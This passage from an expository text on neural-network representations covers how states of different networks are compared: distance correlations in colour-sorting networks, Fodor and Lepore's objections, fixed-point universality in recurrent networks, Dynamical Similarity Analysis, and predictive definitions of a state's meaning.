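| Distance from purple to green | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
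| Correlation with X's distances | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Network Y has one more unit than X and very different coordinates, but each of its distances is three times the corresponding distance in X, so the correlation is perfect. Network Z has two units and uses the same three points as X, but purple and green are swapped, so the correlation drops to 0.5. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or evenly stretching a whole space doesn't change the correlation.

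Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. These were feedforward networks with one hidden layer, and each received a whole sample at once, so the vectors are hidden-layer activations rather than states carried along a sequence.

The researchers gave the networks different "sensory systems" by using four encodings of the samples. Three described the light at 12 wavelengths, as decimals, binary digits or smooth bumps of activity. The fourth, called sequential, gave only the sample's three-digit number in a list ordered by colour. With three hidden units, networks that shared an encoding correlated above 0.87, and networks with different light-based encodings correlated above 0.8.

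The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the decimal and bump encodings already had a correlation of nearly 1 before any network processed them. The binary encoding is a better test, since its correlation with the other two was only about 0.6. Some agreement also follows from the task, because any network that sorts colours well will tend to put two reds close together and a red and a blue far apart.

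A second experiment varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two failed to learn, but those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another when they used the same encoding. This is the strongest result against the claim that spaces of different dimensions cannot be compared. However, the correlation between networks with decimal inputs and networks with sequential inputs was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training. They may be right, but these two kinds of network had the least in common, so comparing them was the most important test for a theory of shared meaning.

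### What Fodor and Lepore can still answer

Churchland called this work a "decisive answer" to the 1992 challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that it answers a different question. The axes in Laakso and Cottrell's spaces are units, whereas the axes in a theory of meaning are properties, such as being heavy or being far from Guadalajara. The experiment shows how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. Showing that similar brain states have similar contents takes a further argument, which Fodor and Lepore say Churchland never gives.

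In another of Fodor and Lepore's examples, your concept of a rock matches mine for hardness, colour and weight, but you have an extra axis for how animate things are, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. Our concepts agree on every axis we share, yet they hardly seem alike. The example works against the idea that a small space can sit inside a larger one, which is how they read Churchland. It works less well against Laakso and Cottrell, who measure distances along all the axes. If turtles are among the test items, your belief will change the distance between rocks and turtles in your space, and the correlation between your distances and mine will fall.

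Their other complaint is harder to meet. A theory of meaning has to support translation and explain why people act on their beliefs, and Fodor and Lepore argue that mere similarity can't do this work. Chains of similarity lead astray: "cat" is like "leopard" because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not like explosions. Correlations have the same weakness. If networks A and B correlate at r_AB, and B and C at r_BC, all we know about A and C is that

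r_AC ≥ r_AB · r_BC − √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

If r_AB and r_BC are both 0.8, r_AC could be as low as 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A defender can say that two networks have the same contents when their correlation is exactly 1, but separately trained networks will almost never reach that.

Fodor and Lepore also ask what makes a state about red. As they read him, Churchland says that causal links to the world give the axes their meaning. They ask why such links should not give every concept its meaning directly, without positions. The question applies to the distance method too. In the example, we could pair a state of X with a state of Y only because we knew that the same red sample had caused both. A network that sorted musical notes might have the same pattern of distances, and nothing in the pattern would show that its states were about sound.

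The method is nonetheless widely used in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, adopted distance-based comparison because it is hard to match individual units of a model to recorded brain cells. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism, and suggest that this could explain some contradictory findings about whether image networks resemble primate vision.

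### Thousands of recurrent networks

A recurrent network's states are related both by the distances between them and by how one state leads to another. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues tested whether networks that learn the same task end up with the same geometry, the same dynamics or both.

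They combined four designs (LSTM, GRU, update gate RNN and ungated RNN) with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation. That made 96 configurations, and they trained each from 30 random starts, giving 2,880 networks for each of three tasks:

- Remember the last pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels.
- Produce a sine wave whose frequency depends on a constant input.
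- Add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, according to a cue.

To compare geometry, the researchers kept the directions that accounted for about 95% of each network's variance, then looked for the linear transformations that made two networks' states correlate most strongly. This method is more forgiving than comparing distances, because the transformations can stretch some directions more than others. The networks still fell into groups by architecture and activation function on all three tasks. In one case from the adding task, a trained network with tanh units correlated better with two untrained networks than with a trained network that used ReLU. This suggests that the score is a poor measure of shared meaning, since the untrained networks had learned nothing.

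The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points at the corners of a rough cube, one for each combination of three remembered pulses, and unstable points between them. The researchers started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where its state went. The resulting maps of points and routes were very similar across designs. In the sine task, each frequency had one fixed point, which the state circled.

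The adding task was a partial exception, because all the designs used an approximate line attractor, as the sentiment classifiers did. The arrangement of the attractor's points still differed by activation function, and the ungated networks stored the total along a single direction while the gated ones spread it over many.

There are two reasons to read the word "universality" cautiously. First, the method can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so in the memory task the researchers discarded networks with an unusual number. These were under 10% of the total, but they were also the most likely to differ from the rest. Second, part of the result follows from the task. Three remembered pulses make eight combinations, and a network that confused any two of them would give wrong outputs. But the task does not require the network to hold each combination at a fixed point,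 or determine which routes connect those points, so that part of the result is a real discovery.

The researchers matched fixed points across networks by ordering them according to each network's readout. The corner that means "+1, −1, +1" is therefore the one that produces those outputs, wherever it lies in the space.

### Relabelling the states

Later work compares the dynamics without looking for fixed points first. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, start from a definition of sameness called topological conjugacy. Two systems with updates f and g are conjugate if there is a continuous, reversible relabelling φ of states such that

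g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

In other words, updating a state and then relabelling it gives the same result as relabelling it and then updating it. For example, let f halve a number and g divide a number by eight. From 2, the first system goes to 1 and then 0.5. From 8, the second goes to 1 and then 0.125. Cubing each state of the first system gives the matching state of the second, so the two are conjugate.

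Nobody can try every possible relabelling, so Ostrow and colleagues' method, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), fits a linear model to each system's recent history. It then compares the two models' matrices, A and B, by finding the smallest value of ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C. On 240 networks trained on the memory task, a comparison of shapes separated the designs, while DSA found almost no difference between them. Ostrow and colleagues consider DSA's result correct because of the earlier fixed-point study. DSA also distinguished three systems whose average paths looked the same but whose dynamics differed.

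*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that the short cut can fail in both directions. It can give a nonzero distance between two conjugate systems, as it does in our halving example. If we apply the formula directly to the two numbers, C can only be 1 or −1 and cancels out, which leaves a distance of 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. The paper also gives pairs of systems that a rotation can match perfectly even though no relabelling of states can.

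Their alternative considers only matches that come from an actual relabelling. It did much better in their tests, but they always supplied a family of candidate relabellings that included the right one. Nobody knows the right family for two trained networks. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, instead train a flexible map to find the relabelling. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *InputDSA*, address another gap by separating a system's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs.

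Even a perfect test of conjugacy would not settle what a state means. If we swap the two states, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), of the parity network that turns its state half a turn for each 1, a 1 still leads from each state to the other and a 0 still changes nothing. The network is therefore conjugate to itself under a relabelling that exchanges "even so far" and "odd so far". We can tell which state means "even so far" only from the starting state and the readout.

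### Meanings that carry over

Defining a state's meaning by what comes next avoids most of these difficulties. Two states can be predictively equivalent even if they belong to different networks. The definition doesn't depend on coordinates, so the networks can have different numbers of units or different designs. Beliefs and automaton states can be shared across networks for the same reason. These definitions also meet Fodor and Lepore's demand that identity of meaning be defined before similarity. Two states have the same meaning if their distributions are equal, and if they are not, a divergence such as the one used to translate neuralese measures how far apart they are.

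States of different networks can share a meaning in this sense only if the networks have the same outputs, or outputs that we can convert. For example, when two language models divide text into different tokens, we can compare the probabilities they give to whole strings. This kind of meaning doesn't include the truth conditions that Fodor and Lepore want from a theory of meaning. We can't derive from a comparison of predictions that "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead.

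Defining a state's meaning by its position requires an argument that distance between states matches difference in meaning, and the two can fail to match even within a single network. In the two-unit network that rejects strings containing bb, the states (0, 0) and (1, 0) are as far apart as (0, 1) and (1, 1), but only the first two differ in meaning.

Researchers can sometimes argue that states of different networks share a meaning, as Riechers and colleagues did with their affine maps from states to beliefs. With such a map for each network, one can compare the decoded beliefs directly, without comparing the states' positions.
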